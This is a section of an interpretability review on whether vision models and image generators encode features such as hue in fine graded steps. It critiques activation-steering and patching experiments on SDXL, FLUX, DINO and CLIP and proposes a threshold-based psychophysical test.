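Fel and colleagues trained their block-sparse featuriser on one layer of the image generator SDXL. They then asked SDXL for a picture of a pretzel and ran four steps of image generation while holding the block for pretzels at a chosen value. To keep their changes close to natural activations, they took each value from activations the block had produced. Different values gave different pretzels, so position within the block affects the image.

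For a more orderly test, they used blocks for a hat, a man and coffee. To each block's activations they fitted a Kohonen map, a grid of points that bends to follow a cloud of data. They then set the block to each grid point in turn and generated an image. Images from the same part of the grid looked alike, and the subject stayed recognisable. The grid's two axes had no clear meaning.

The researchers judged smoothness by looking at the images. They did not measure how much the image changed from one grid point to the next, or compare these changes with those produced by moving the same distance in other directions. They assumed that dense regions of a block are natural states, and inferred from this that the activations stayed within their normal range. They did not measure whether this was so, although they say it can be computed. But the featuriser finds blocks in one layer's activations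 as a whole, and a value that is normal for a block may be unusual alongside the other blocks active at that moment.

Any continuous network should also produce smooth changes if the steps are small enough. A researcher could make the test informative by dividing the perceptual difference between neighbouring images by the distance moved and looking for places where the ratio rises sharply. Even a clear result for hats would be weak evidence about how fine-grained the representations are, since nobody has a scale for how much one hat differs from another.

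### Moving colour

Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, encoded 300 plain coloured images with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, whose code has four channels. Three directions in this code accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. One followed intensity, and the other two formed a rough hue circle with green–magenta and blue–orange axes. The circular correlation between an image's hue and its angle on this circle had a magnitude of 0.69, so the match is far from exact.

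Arias and colleagues then set channels to zero and decoded the rest. They used 80 grey images of shapes and measured how much of the recoverable structure each channel could restore by itself. The first restored 72 percent. The fourth, which mainly carries the blue–orange axis, still restored 56 percent, so it mixes colour with shape. Removing a channel shows that the decoder depends on it, but not whether the decoder distinguishes its intermediate values. The decoder also turns a code of zeros into a colour, which the researchers describe as the average of the training images, so zero doesn't represent an absence of colour.

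In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) did move colour to intermediate values in another image generator, FLUX. They found that hue forms a circle in FLUX's code, with saturation as the distance from the centre and lightness along a third axis. They used only six hues, black and white as reference points to work out a formula linking positions in this space to colours. Partway through generation, they shifted the code towards one of 51 target colours and measured the colour of the finished image.

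| Method | Mean hue error, plain images | Mean hue error, objects |
|---|---|---|
| No colour specified | 88° | 86° |
| Colour in the written prompt | 24° | 30° |
| Shifting the code | 8° | 14° |

Guessing hues at random would give an error of 90 degrees. Because the formula interpolates between reference hues 60 degrees apart, an error of 8 degrees is good evidence that the generator uses intermediate positions on the circle. But the error doesn't measure grain, because if every image came out 8 degrees too yellow, two targets 1 degree apart could still produce reliably different colours. The experiment would have to include pairs of close targets to show this.

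Santamaria and colleagues come closer to a psychophysical scale, because they used CIEDE2000 units to measure the steady colour shift that offsetting a channel produces. The effect of an offset also depends on the starting colour, so they trained a small network to predict the offset needed to change one measured colour into another. With this network, FLUX produced the colour specified by a numerical code in 81 percent of cases on one set of named colours, compared with about 6 percent without it. They also show objects in several close shades of one colour.

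This is the strongest interventional evidence that a network uses a graded code. But it comes from autoencoders trained to reproduce pixels, a task at which a decoder would fail if it ignored small colour differences. It doesn't show that an encoder trained to match photographs with captions uses such a code.

### Encoders without a decoder

An encoder such as DINO or CLIP produces no image or answer, so researchers must attach something to it to get an output they can watch. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) multiplied single SAE features in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 by 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. It then ran the rest of the encoder, turned the result into an image with a separately trained decoder, and encoded that image again to check whether the feature had changed in the intended direction. The graded steps in this design change a feature's strength. If an SAE has split orientation into many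 features, doubling the one for 40 degrees gives a stronger response to a curve at 40 degrees but does not rotate the curve to 45.

Other interventions swap categories. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects encoders to a small language model and edits selected patches, for example to replace "cat" with "dog" or "night" with "morning". These edits changed the model's descriptions when the encoder was DINOv2 but not when it was CLIP. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* swaps the encoder's activations at the positions of dots between two charts. Dot position is continuous, so the same method could move a dot by smaller and smaller amounts until the answer stopped changing. None of these experiments changes hue, tilt, size or depth in small steps within an encoder and measures the response.

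### States the network never enters

If an intervention changes the output, the altered activations can affect what the network does, but they may not have this effect when the network processes ordinary images. In the two-unit code for hue, every natural vector has a length of 1. Copying only the first unit from a hue of 0 degrees into the vector for 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41, so no hue produces it. Grant and colleagues prove that copying single coordinates between natural states can produce a state outside the natural range, for almost any shape of that range. They also found that three common methods produce such states in practice, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction.

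Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small example with two classes of input, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input made the network classify it as A, which would suggest that the change worked through the network's usual mechanism. But in one of the two cases, the answer changed only because of a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. A change that has no effect on the answer in one context can also alter it in another, so an intervention may have affected the network even when the answer stays the same.

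Even the choice of neutral value affects the result. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) studies registers, extra vectors in DINO models that don't belong to any image patch. It compares setting them to zero with replacing them with their average, matched noise or registers from other images, and argues that zeroing exaggerates how much the network depends on their content. A vector of zeros may disrupt the network simply because it is unusual, whereas registers from other images are realistic activations with the wrong content.

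One could object that every experiment creates unusual conditions, and that neuroscientists learn a great deal by stimulating neurons artificially. Grant and colleagues partly agree, since they hold that the harm from unnatural activations depends on the claim being tested. An unnatural state is enough to show that a decoder can turn an internal quantity into colour. But showing that the network normally distinguishes two reds by that quantity requires activations close to those that the two reds produce. To keep activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues added a penalty when they searched for the part of the activations to swap. The penalty favours results that resemble natural activations with the intended values, and a small penalty did not reduce the accuracy of the interventions.

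### Steps the size of a threshold

A psychophysical version of these experiments would use a discrimination threshold to set the size of the change to the activations. Suppose that a multimodal model is shown two paint chips in one picture and picks the more orange one 75 percent of the time when they differ by 3 degrees of hue. The researcher then shows it two identical chips and, at the image patches covering one of them, replaces only the part of the activations thought to carry hue with values recorded from a chip 3 degrees more orange. The researcher again asks which chip is more orange, varying the chips' positions so that a preference for one side cancels out.

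If the model picks the altered chip 75 percent of the time, the replaced part accounts for all of its ability to tell the two hues apart. If it picks that chip only 60 percent of the time, the change had about 38 percent of the effect of a real difference in hue, because 60 percent is 0.25 standard deviations above guessing on the cumulative normal curve and 75 percent is 0.67. A change of the same length in the direction of lightness should have much less effect. If it has just as much, the model may be responding to any disturbance.

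The step could also be set to a human threshold, but that would test something else. A model with a threshold of 3 degrees, where people have one of 2, might still respond slightly to a 2-degree change, and its choices over many trials would show this.

The researcher would have to repeat the test at many starting hues and keep the results separate. Suppose that a model sorts hues into bins 10 degrees wide, always answers correctly when two chips fall into different bins, and otherwise guesses. A 3-degree step crosses a boundary for 30 percent of starting hues, so the average success rate is 65 percent. As the step grows, the average rises in a straight line to 100 percent at 10 degrees, without a jump. At any single starting hue, however, the model's success rate would jump from 50 to 100 percent at one step size. The same problem affects Miao and colleagues' curves, because each one combines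 up to 4,096 vectors that could switch at different moments.
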